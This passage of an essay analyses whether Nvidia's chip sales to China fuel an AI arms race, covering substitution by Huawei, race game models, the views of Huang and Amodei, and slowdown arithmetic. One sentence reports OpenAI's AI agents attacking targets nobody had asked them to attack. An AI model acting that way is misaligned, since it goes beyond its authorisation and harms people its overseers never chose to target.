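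MacAskill's imaginary graduate gives two-thirds of her income to charity. A chip maker that pays its profits to shareholders can't use that part of the defence, but it might still claim to be a better supplier than its rival. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a similar claim by British politicians, who argued that arming Saudi Arabia put Britain in a position to limit the unjust harm the Saudis did in a war. Nvidia could say that it screens customers in China and Huawei would not. That claim works only if the screening is real and Nvidia is willing to lose sales over it.

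A related excuse is that one shipment is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story. In a village, 100 people are each eating a bowl of 100 beans when 100 bandits raid it, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, yet all the villagers lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is the same as stealing one whole lunch.

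*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) offers a stricter proof. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and each raised hand turns up a machine that causes one victim discomfort by one level. The victim can't tell neighbouring levels apart, but level 0 is painless and level 1,000 is horrible. The excuse for raising a hand assumes that no level is worse than the one just below it, and that an act is permissible if it is certain not to make the victim worse off.

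Elga shows that the two claims can't both be true. Imagine a lottery with 1,000 equally likely results and two possible tickets for the victim:

- Ticket A gives a level from 1 to 1,000.
- Ticket B gives a level from 0 to 999.

Whichever result comes up, ticket A gives a level one higher than ticket B. If a level is never worse than the one just below it, ticket A is certain not to leave the victim worse off, so it would be permissible to choose it for the victim. But both tickets offer the same chance of every level from 1 to 999. They differ only in that ticket A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of the horrible level, where ticket B has the same chance of no pain. Ticket A is plainly worse, and it can't be permissible to impose it on someone when the alternative is ticket B. At least one of the two claims must therefore be false.

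A chip seller can't excuse a sale just because each shipment adds imperceptibly to a rival's military computing. But Elga's proof doesn't apply when another seller steps in. In his example, the machine runs at a lower level if one person keeps a hand down, but the level doesn't change if somebody else immediately raises a hand instead. Likewise, if one of Glover's bandits holds back and a substitute takes his place, the villagers lose just as much.

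Christensen argues that an arms sale can add harm even when another supplier would have filled the order. The sale can insult the people whom the buyer oppresses by suggesting that the seller cares little about their interests, and he calls the resulting distress an "expressed harm". Only one seller can fill a particular order, so the physical harm from one sale replaces the harm from another. But any number of sellers can make offers, and each offer is a further insult. For example, the British government has invited officials from Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia to a London arms fair, and an invitation from another country would not have cancelled the message sent by Britain's.

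A seller might object that it deals with oppressive governments only when its goods would make no difference. Christensen answers that victims have no reason to believe this, since they can't see the seller's intentions. He allows that a seller could prove its good faith, for instance by giving much of the proceeds from tear gas sales to the protesters. Secret sales would avoid the insult too, but he thinks the arms trade needs more openness for other reasons, such as exposing corruption.

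The reply is strongest when a chip maker seeks business from a police force known for persecuting dissidents. It is much weaker when the buyer is an online shop, since few people would find that sale insulting. An arms race also has no obvious group of victims to insult. Christensen himself says expressed harms must be weighed against any good a sale does, so a sale with large benefits could still be justified. For most chip sales, then, a seller who accepts the moral premise has to ask whether another supplier really would fill the gap.

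### How easily arms buyers change suppliers

*If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, examines whether another supplier would fill the gap when a country refuses to sell weapons. It finds that a government's ability to switch suppliers depends on five things: how seriously it is threatened, how much it can make at home, how many suppliers it already has, whether others offer a comparable product it can afford, and whether it can get parts and training. Rifles are easy to replace because many countries make them and one can usually substitute for another. Advanced fighter aircraft are harder to replace because few countries make them and an air force that switches needs new spare parts, mechanics and training.

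Pakistan turned to China whenever the United States suspended deliveries. During the Cold War, China supplied mostly small arms and less advanced equipment, so it only partly replaced American supplies. China's products later improved, and the two countries now make a fighter together, but Pakistan has also made concessions to keep its American F-16s flying. For advanced aircraft, the substitution rate (the share of refused supply that a buyer replaces from other sources in a given period) was low at first and rose over several decades.

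Turkey had fewer options because its armed forces use equipment built to NATO standards. When American supplies fell, it bought mainly from other NATO members, which often restricted their own sales at the same time. After Turkey bought a Russian air defence system, the United States removed it from the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey then pressed for more F-16s and had not switched to Russian jets when the Stimson Center published its brief.

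Turkey's experience also gives a reason for caution, because an embargo that seemed effective in 1976 helped to create a new supplier. The American embargo of 1975 to 1978 led Turkey to invest in its own arms industry, and it kept investing after the embargo ended. It eventually cut the foreign share of its defence equipment from 70% to 30% and became a significant exporter.

Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the Stimson Center calls for larger statistical studies. It also says that buyers are less likely to change suppliers over narrow conditions than over a complete cut-off, which is useful to a company choosing how to limit its sales.

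Like fighter aircraft, and unlike rifles, good AI chips are made by only a few companies. Developers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips also have to adapt it before they can use Huawei's. But data centres don't have to be compatible with NATO allies' equipment, and China has far more money and engineers to develop substitutes than Turkey had in 1975.

### What Huawei can supply

In 2024, Huawei reportedly made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia had slowed down most of these GPUs to meet American rules, but Chinese companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered them in large numbers.

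Huawei has grown quickly since then. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also slower. Its best for 2026, the Ascend 950, has half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and about a seventh that of the newer B300. With a quarter as many chips at a seventh of the speed, Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

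That ratio exaggerates how hard it would be to replace Nvidia's sales to China, because most of Nvidia's output goes elsewhere. A more useful comparison is between Huawei's production and the order that a seller might refuse. The H200 has about the same computing speed as the H100, with more memory. A buyer that lost 100,000 H200s would need about 200,000 Ascend 950s to match their speed, which is around 13% of Huawei's production for the year. Huawei makes enough chips to replace one order of that size, but replacing ten would take more than it makes in a year.

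Even one order may be hard to replace, because Huawei can already sell everything it makes. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that when Huawei brought forward several future chips in September 2026, it admitted that supply could not keep up. Suppose that Nvidia refuses Alibaba, and Alibaba then outbids another Chinese company for Huawei's chips. Alibaba has replaced its whole order, a substitution rate of 100%, but the other company goes without, so the rate for China as a whole is zero. A seller worried about what a particular laboratory will do needs the buyer's rate, while one worried about a race between states needs the country's.

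Chinese firms can also get access to chips from outside China. Epoch AI thinks smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia GPUs in 2024, and some Chinese firms rent chips abroad. If only Nvidia limited its sales, AMD might also take some of its orders.

Memory is one of the main limits on Huawei. In September 2025, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, announced that the company had its own high-bandwidth memory (InnovationAus, *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*). More than a year later, no Chinese company was making such memory in volume, and Huawei had not named the source of the memory it was shipping (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year*). In early December 2026, Huawei asked prospective buyers of its Ascend 960DT to find their own memory (Peddie 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). Huawei's researchers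 are due to present a new memory design at a conference in February 2027, with a connection twice as wide as the latest standard, but that is still far from mass production.

Manufacturing is the other main limit. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Somala and Bye don't expect China to produce equivalent machines before 2030. Huawei therefore plans to make its chips bigger, which leads to more defects, and to redesign them for the lower-precision numbers that AI models increasingly use. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't use this technique until 2030, about two years after Nvidia's are due to. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind for the rest of the decade.

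Buyers can partly make up for slow chips by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips and rivals an Nvidia system with 72, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Somala and Bye add that Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, though distant chips will communicate more slowly than nearby ones. Because this approach uses up scarce chips faster, it helps a single developer more than it helps China as a whole.

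The evidence from Chinese AI models is mixed. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, so large-scale training on domestic hardware is possible. The same year, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips but had persistent technical problems. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. Running a finished model is easier than training one because the chips don't have to work together for weeks without failing. Huawei wants its chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Domestic chips will probably replace Nvidia's for running models before they replace them for training the largest ones.

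### Nvidia's falling share and Beijing's import limits

Market share, however, seems to support the claim that other suppliers would fill the gap. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, were set to dominate chip sales for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected local chips to take nearly the whole market.

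But a supplier's share can rise without any increase in its output. If Nvidia sold nothing in China, domestic companies would have almost all of the market even if they made no extra chips, so their 90% could be 90% of a much smaller total. To estimate the substitution rate, a seller needs to compare the number and speed of the chips Chinese buyers obtained with what they would have obtained if Nvidia had kept selling.

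Nvidia's share has also fallen because the Chinese government has discouraged purchases. In September 2025, China's internet regulator ordered leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to a Financial Times report cited by InnovationAus. That same week, Chinese authorities accused Nvidia of breaking the country's anti-monopoly law. After Washington agreed to allow H200 sales, Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

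These limits partly support the inconsequence argument and partly weaken it. When Beijing blocks a shipment, Nvidia's refusal to send it would have no effect, whether or not Huawei could replace it. A seller that gives up no sale should not take credit for restraint. But a government has little need to forbid companies to buy foreign chips if they already prefer local ones. The September 2025 order therefore suggests that Chinese buyers did not regard Huawei's chips as equivalent, at least at the price and in the quantity available.

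### Whether American restrictions built up Huawei

Critics of export controls argue that the controls created the competitor they were supposed to hold back. According to Forrester, Eric Xu said at Huawei's 2025 conference that the controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete, though he has an interest in saying that American pressure made Huawei stronger. The critics' argument is plausible because customers who can't buy from Nvidia give Huawei revenue to invest, and their engineers find and fix the faults in its software. Turkey's arms industry developed in much the same way. Geopolitechs describes a possible outcome in which Chinese developers are locked into domestic platforms and have no reason to return to Nvidia.

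Beijing might have built up its own chip industry even without the controls. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted the A100. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, although by then the United States had restricted the company's access to American technology. Beijing's import limits are stronger evidence. In September 2025, it told companies to cancel their Nvidia orders, two months after Washington had agreed to license the H20 again. Beijing was turning away chips it was allowed to buy, so it evidently wanted its own industry for reasons beyond the latest American rule. But it may have learned from earlier rules that American supply is unreliable, in which case the controls are still partly to blame.

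China would probably have built an AI chip industry anyway, and the controls probably made it a higher priority. A seller deciding whether to refuse an order should count only the growth its own refusal would cause, which would exclude most of Huawei's growth since 2024.

American restrictions on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips it can make for them. Somala and Bye attribute much of Huawei's lag to the limits on manufacturing. A chip designer that refuses Chinese buyers sends Huawei more customers without further limiting its production. While the manufacturing limits remain in force, Huawei can't do much with those extra customers right away. If governments relaxed the limits, the same refusal would help Huawei much more. Geopolitechs cites a Financial Times report that Huawei had three chip factories under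 construction with a combined capacity greater than SMIC's on comparable production lines, so the limits may loosen even without a change in policy.

### An illustrative calculation

Refusing a sale can reduce a country's chip supply at first but increase it later. Suppose, for example, that a chip maker refuses a single order for 100,000 chips from buyers in one country. If the substitution rate is 60%, the buyers replace 60,000 chips and go without 40,000. But suppose the refusal also gives a domestic rival a protected market, which lets it make 10,000 more chips each year than it otherwise would. After four years, the extra chips have made up the shortfall. From then on, the country has more chips than if the seller had accepted the order.

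If $Q$ is the number of chips refused, $s$ the substitution rate and $g$ the rival's extra output per year, the shortfall after $t$ years is:

$$\text{shortfall} = Q(1 - s) - gt$$

The shortfall reaches zero after $Q(1-s)/g$ years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative assumption | Chips removed at first | Years until the effect is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 100,000 refused, 60% replaced, 10,000 extra a year | 40,000 | 4 |
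| 200,000 refused | 80,000 | 8 |
| 30% replaced | 70,000 | 7 |
| 90% replaced | 10,000 | 1 |
| 100% replaced | 0 | None: the refusal helps the rival from the start |
| 5,000 extra a year | 40,000 | 8 |
| 20,000 extra a year | 40,000 | 2 |
| No extra output | 40,000 | Never |

The inconsequence argument is strictly true only in the row where buyers replace all the lost supply, and in that case refusing to sell is counterproductive if it also strengthens a rival. In the other rows, the argument is false at first but may become true later.

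The calculation treats all chips as equally fast. If the replacements and the rival's extra chips are only half as fast as the originals, which is roughly how the Ascend 950 compares with the H200, the 60,000 replacements are equivalent to 30,000 originals. The refusal then removes the equivalent of 70,000 originals. The rival's extra output is equivalent to only 5,000 originals a year, so the effect lasts 14 years.

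It also assumes that the rival's extra output stays the same each year. If the protected market lets the rival make 10,000 extra chips in the first year, 20,000 in the second and 30,000 in the third, as it might if Glover's spiral took hold, the original shortfall disappears early in the third year. If the seller refuses to sell 100,000 chips every year and the rival's extra output stays at 10,000, the country's shortfall grows by 30,000 chips a year. If the rival's extra output instead grows by 10,000 every year, the rival takes seven years to make up the shortfall.

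When the shortfall reaches zero, the buyers have as many chips as they would have had otherwise, but they have still lost computing time. In the starting case, they lose the equivalent of 80,000 chips running for a year. If all the chips keep working, the rival supplier's extra output takes another four years to make up that loss. Whether the lost time matters depends on what the buyers would have done with it. A delay of a few years is a modest commercial loss for a company using the chips to recommend products to shoppers, but it could be decisive for a government trying to reach a military capability before another country does.

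The seller knows only one of the three inputs, the size of the order. It can get some idea of the substitution rate by asking how long buyers wait for Huawei's chips and what they pay. Nobody can measure the rival's extra output directly, because that requires knowing what Huawei would have made otherwise. Huawei is short of both chips and memory in late 2026, so China could probably replace much less than 60% of a large refused order from its own factories within a year. That estimate would need revising once a Chinese company made high-bandwidth memory in volume.

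## Judging whether restraint would slow an arms race

Refusing to sell chips to a country can leave it with fewer chips and still fail to slow an arms race, because both sides react to the refusal. The seller also has to be clear about whether it wants denial or a general slowdown, which people often confuse. Denial means withholding chips from one side so that its rival keeps a lead. A general slowdown means supplying everyone less quickly so that all sides advance more slowly. Someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast has a reason to want a general slowdown, but a chip maker that turns away Chinese buyers and sends the same chips to American developers has only practised denial, because the total supply of chips is unchanged.

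### A race game with numbers

Suppose two countries, A and B, are rivals, and the main chip makers are in A. Each country can either hold, buying only the chips its economy needs, or build, buying more to get ahead. Building costs $c_A$ for A and $c_B$ for B. If only one country builds, it gains 4 from its lead and the other loses 8. If both build, neither gets ahead, but both still pay for the extra chips. The units are arbitrary. The loss is larger than the gain because governments usually fear domination by a rival more than they want to dominate it.

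| | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −8, B gets 4 − $c_B$ |
| **A builds** | A gets 4 − $c_A$, B gets −8 | A gets −$c_A$, B gets −$c_B$ |

If B does not build, A gains by building only when building costs less than 4. If B builds, A loses 8 unless it also builds, so it builds whenever the cost is below 8. The same thresholds apply to B.

When building costs more than 8, neither country builds. Between 4 and 8, they face a security dilemma, in which each builds only if it expects the other to. Both may hold off for years or both may race, depending on how much they trust each other. Below 4, both build regardless of what they expect the other to do. At a cost of 3, each country spends 3 and gains no lead, so both end up worse off than if neither had built. Cheaper chips can therefore start a race between countries that would otherwise have held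 off.

Denial raises B's cost. The effect depends on A's own cost and on how B reacts:

| Situation | A's cost | B's cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately priced chips for both | 6 | 6 | Both hold or both build, depending on what they expect |
| Cheap chips for both | 3 | 3 | Both build |
| Denial, with moderately priced chips for A | 6 | 10 | Both hold |
| Denial, with cheap chips for A | 3 | 10 | A builds and B holds, so A gets a lead |
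| Partial denial, with cheap chips for A | 3 | 6 | Both build |
| Denial that alarms B, so that B expects to lose 12 by falling behind | 6 | 10 | Both hold or both build, depending on what they expect |
| Denial that leads B to make its own cheap chips | 6 | 3 | Both build |

Denying chips to B stops the race when building costs A 6 and B 10. B can't afford to build, and A, no longer worried about B, has no reason to. If building costs A only 3, A builds anyway because it wants the lead for its own sake. Partial denial does even less, because B still builds, just at a higher cost.

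Denial can also make B build faster. Suppose building would cost each country 6, and both are holding back when A cuts off B's supply. B may conclude that A will build and use its lead against B. If B now expects to lose 12 by falling behind, even a cost of 10 won't deter it. Or B may invest in its own factories. If those eventually bring its cost down to 3, B will build regardless of what A does, and A will have to follow.

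Recent American policy looks more like the cases in which A builds anyway. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington came to aim both to help American companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) and to slow China down. Withholding chips from China for those reasons might put the United States ahead, but it gives China little reason to relax.

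A general slowdown raises the cost for both countries. In this game, raising it from 3 to 10 would end the race. Raising it to 6 would not, but it would make an agreement possible, because a country that believed the other was keeping its promise to hold would no longer gain by breaking its own.

Real governments choose whether to build and how much, and they can't always tell what a rival has chosen. Most buyers of AI chips are companies with customers to serve, and they would keep buying even if both governments chose not to build.

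### Sellers who supply both rivals

Economists have studied what happens when several countries sell weapons into the same rivalry. *Arms Trade and Arms Races* (Garcia-Alonso and Levine, 2007) reviews this work and concludes that strategic interaction between exporters increases the benefits of coordinating export controls and industrial policy.

A simple example shows why exporters need to coordinate. Suppose that two countries export weapons to the same region. Each shipment earns the exporter 5 but makes the region more dangerous, which harms each of the two countries by 3. A country that considers only its own interests sells, because it gains 5 − 3 = 2 from each shipment. If both sell, each earns 5 but loses 6 from the danger of two shipments, so each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had sold. Yet a country that stops alone does worse still, because it earns nothing and loses 3 from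 the other's sale. Industrial policy makes a promise of restraint harder to keep, because a government that has subsidised a weapons factory has jobs to protect and goods to sell.

A company that supplies both rivals has a further reason to sell. In the middle range of the race game, an order from B leads A to order more, so the seller profits from both orders. For AI chips, scarce production limits this effect. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for the output of AI models seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. While chips are this scarce, a chip sold to China is often one fewer for an American buyer. Such a sale narrows the gap between the countries by two chips, since one side gains a chip and the other loses one, but the seller's revenue hardly changes.

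There is also an economic argument that trade between rivals reduces their incentive to arm. *Arming in the Global Economy* models two countries that compete for productive resources and trade with each other. A country that seized more resources would export more goods, and the extra supply would lower their price, so it would gain less from conquest. But trade also makes both countries richer, and they may spend some of the extra income on weapons. The argument is also about ordinary goods, such as clothes or steel, so it gives Washington a reason to keep trading with China in general but only weak support for selling chips that might be part of the armament.

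### The case for a shared American platform

Huang gave a detailed strategic defence of selling to China in his April 2026 interview with Patel. He wants developers everywhere to build on American hardware, and he says half of the world's AI developers are in China. Chinese companies also publish many open models. If those models run best on Nvidia's chips, a business in India or the Middle East that adopts one has a reason to buy Nvidia's chips. Huang fears that if Nvidia leaves China, developers there will tune their models for Huawei's hardware, and that the spread of those models will then help Huawei sell its hardware in other markets. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

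Patel doubted that buyers are so firmly tied to one platform. He pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China without stopping Chinese companies from making rivals to them. Huang replied that people can easily change their brand of car, but that replacing a computing platform takes enormous time and effort. Both may be right about different customers. A small company probably uses whatever works straight away, while a large developer can afford engineers to adapt its software. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. The largest buyers, who matter most in an arms race, can evidently use other chips.

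The platform argument is also mainly about who profits from AI, whereas an arms race is about what governments can do with it. Patel asked how Chinese developers' use of Nvidia's hardware would help the United States if they were the first to find the flaws in American software. Huang agreed that this would not be good and said, "let's not let it happen". When Patel asked again how a shared platform would prevent such attacks, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

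Huang's other points bear more directly on the race. He said that American developers get Nvidia's newest chips first, and that nobody was proposing to ship everything to China. In the race game, this policy resembles partial denial, in which A gets cheap chips, B pays a moderate price, and both countries build. Huang also claimed that the United States has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, which would make a few more chips for China unimportant. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. At that ratio of about seven to one, additional sales could noticeably change the balance.

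He also warned against turning China into an enemy. He would rather have American and Chinese researchers talk and agree on what not to use AI for. This is his best argument about the race, because a frightened rival may build even when building is expensive. But researchers can talk whether or not Nvidia sells chips to China, so the argument supports sales only if refusing to sell would stop them from talking.

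Sales also bring in money for research. Huang asked Patel to acknowledge that any additional sale helps the American technology industry. The argument is weak while chips are scarce, because if Nvidia refuses one buyer, it can sell the chip to another and spend that money on research. The argument would be stronger if supply caught up with demand.

Patel noticed a tension between two of Huang's beliefs, that Nvidia can beat Huawei in China because its chips are better and that Chinese developers would do the same things without Nvidia's chips. Huang answered that people take what they can get when there is nothing better. That makes the two beliefs compatible, but it also implies that Nvidia's chips give Chinese developers something extra. Huang accepted this a moment later, saying "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He then listed the benefits to American technology, so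 his argument holds only if those benefits outweigh the extra computing power that China gets.

### Whether dependence gives leverage

Selling to a rival might also make it dependent. If China's AI industry ran on American chips, Washington could threaten to cut off the supply, and Beijing might behave more cautiously.

The threat would have some force even though nobody can take back chips after delivery. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a country that stopped adding chips would have only 38% (1/2.6) of the computing power it needed to keep pace after one year, and about 15% after two. Chinese companies would replace some of the lost supply by buying from Huawei, but they probably couldn't replace all of it for a year or two.

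However, Huang has said that China's armed forces won't rely on American chips because the supply could be limited at any time. If he is right, the threat of cutting off supply has less effect on the armed forces, whose behaviour Washington most wants to influence, than on shops and internet companies. The armed forces might still benefit indirectly by using models that civilian companies trained on American chips.

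A threat to stop supplies changes a buyer's behaviour only if supplies continue when the buyer behaves well. Washington did not publicly tie its H20 ban, or the reversal, to anything the buyers had done, so they could not learn how to keep their supply. Every cut-off also gives buyers another reason to find a different supplier, so Washington can make a serious threat only a few times.

Governments have made similar claims for conventional weapons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that supporters of American arms sales tend to overstate the benefits and often ignore the disadvantages. Chips may give a seller less leverage than fighter aircraft, because an air force needs a steady supply of spare parts from the maker, while a data centre can run for years on the chips it already has.

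### The case for keeping a lead

Amodei opposes selling China advanced chips because he fears what its government would do with powerful AI. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he said the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. He also argued that China makes too few chips to overtake the United States without American ones.

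In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei rejects the idea of a shared platform because he thinks AI will change the balance of power much more than the internet did. He imagines a data centre with the abilities of 100 million geniuses, 10 million of whom could work on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He would let democracies share chips freely with one another while denying them to adversaries.

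Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, similarly told the US Senate in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under American control that could allow China to close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

Amodei told Schneider, the host of the podcast ChinaTalk, that his fear of a race and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed", although the argument he and Anthropic make for controls is about winning and might seem to favour a faster race. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that when American and Chinese developers are neck and neck, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and would then be in a better position to discuss safety with China.

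Mythos Preview, the flaw-finding model that prompted Patel's uranium comparison, shows how a lead in AI can help. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access in April 2026 so they could repair their products. Firefox's makers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government might have had the first chance to exploit those bugs.

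A lead over China makes AI safer only if American developers use the extra time for safety, and they still compete with one another. A company that is two years ahead of China but only three months ahead of an American competitor may feel almost as hurried as before, because denying chips to China does nothing to reduce that competition.

It is also uncertain how large a lead the United States can gain by denying chips to China. By late 2026, four years after the first controls, the United States had received about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet Amodei wrote that American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggling, loopholes and distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). If that is right, a chip maker's refusal to sell will have limited effect until someone stops distillation as well.

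Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. In the race game, the answer depends on whether B thinks it can still catch up. A country that expects to lose a great deal and thinks it has little time left may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

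### What people in China say about the controls

According to Anthropic's *2028*, executives at leading Chinese AI developers say a shortage of computing power is one of the main things holding them back, and they blame export controls. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that supplying the restricted chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Anthropic adds that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who may be trying to influence American policy. The executives also have an interest, because they want the chips. But their complaints are consistent with Huawei's shortage of chips and hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China already has plenty.

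The same cloud executive dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. That remark weakens the case for selling, because it suggests that Chinese companies would buy American chips and develop their own at the same time. In that case, sales would give China more computing power now without making it dependent on American chips for long.

American success also appears to alarm people in China. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while its opponent had "mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". One analyst does not speak for the government, but such fear can make a country build despite a high cost. Anthropic also reports that Chinese military strategists hope AI will help their forces catch up with and eventually surpass those of the United States.

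The US and Chinese governments still cooperate a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit anyone's chips, but it might keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

### Whether a chip maker could slow everyone down

The case for a general slowdown does not depend on which country is ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that developers needed more time to make it safe. Amodei was also worried by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Earlier calls for a pause made little sense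 to him because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about the risks, but he now thinks researchers could use the time well.

Amodei asked AI developers, not chip makers, to slow down. But every large developer needs chips, so in principle chip makers could slow all of them at once.

The brake would have to be strong, because supply is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Suppose that growth continues at 2.5 times a year and that chip makers permanently sell a fraction $x$ less than they otherwise would. Sales then reach any given level later by:

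$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)}{\ln 2.5}$$

| Cut in total sales | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 weeks |
| 25% | just under 4 months |
| 50% | 9 months |
| 60% | 1 year |
| 84% | 2 years |

Chip makers would have to cut their total sales by between 60% and 84% to gain the year or two that Amodei wants. If a company with half the market halved its own sales, it would reduce the total by 25% and gain less than four months, even if competitors sold no extra chips. These figures are for computing power, and the delay to AI itself would be different because developers also keep getting more from the same hardware. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than raw computing power.

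If one chip designer sold less, its competitors would probably sell more. If Nvidia ordered fewer chips from TSMC, for example, TSMC could use some of the spare capacity to make chips for Google or AMD. Restraint by one designer might therefore change who sells the chips more than how many are made. TSMC, or ASML further up the supply chain, could slow the whole industry more effectively.

A cut would also fall hardest on users it wasn't meant to slow. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top AI companies, though OpenAI's has been growing faster than the world total. Suppose the leading developers take 30% of new chips and total supply falls by 25%. If they can outbid everyone else, they can keep their full amount by buying 40% of what remains. Everyone else, including hospitals and universities, would then lose more than a third of their supply. To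 slow the leading developers, a chip maker would have to limit its sales to them directly.

A general slowdown by American chip makers could also narrow the American lead, because Huawei would not take part. Suppose 72 of every 100 new units of computing power go to the United States and 10 go to China, and Chinese makers supply half of China's. If American makers halve their sales everywhere, the United States gets 36 units and China gets 7.5, so the ratio falls from about seven to one to about five to one. Achieving both a slower race and an American lead would require slowing American developers while denying China more chips than before. Amodei recommends roughly this combination. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.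 In the race game, this combination moves the countries towards the one case where denial slows the race, with a cost of 6 for A and 10 for B, but it works only if China isn't too alarmed.

Nvidia, the largest chip maker, seems unwilling to slow the race. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him within a day. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had publicly disagreed two days earlier.

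### What a six-week training delay achieves

Amodei then announced, on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

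A six-week delay to a large training run may substantially affect Anthropic's commercial position, but it seems to do very little to slow AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median result was only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Most of the lost time is made up because Anthropic's researchers keep running smaller experiments and improving their methods during the delay, and they can use what they learn when the large training run begins.

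Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland expects this to delay progress more than the training delay would if it continues throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Since both estimates come from one model, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The waits have a larger effect than the training delay because they apply to every new model, but in the meantime researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

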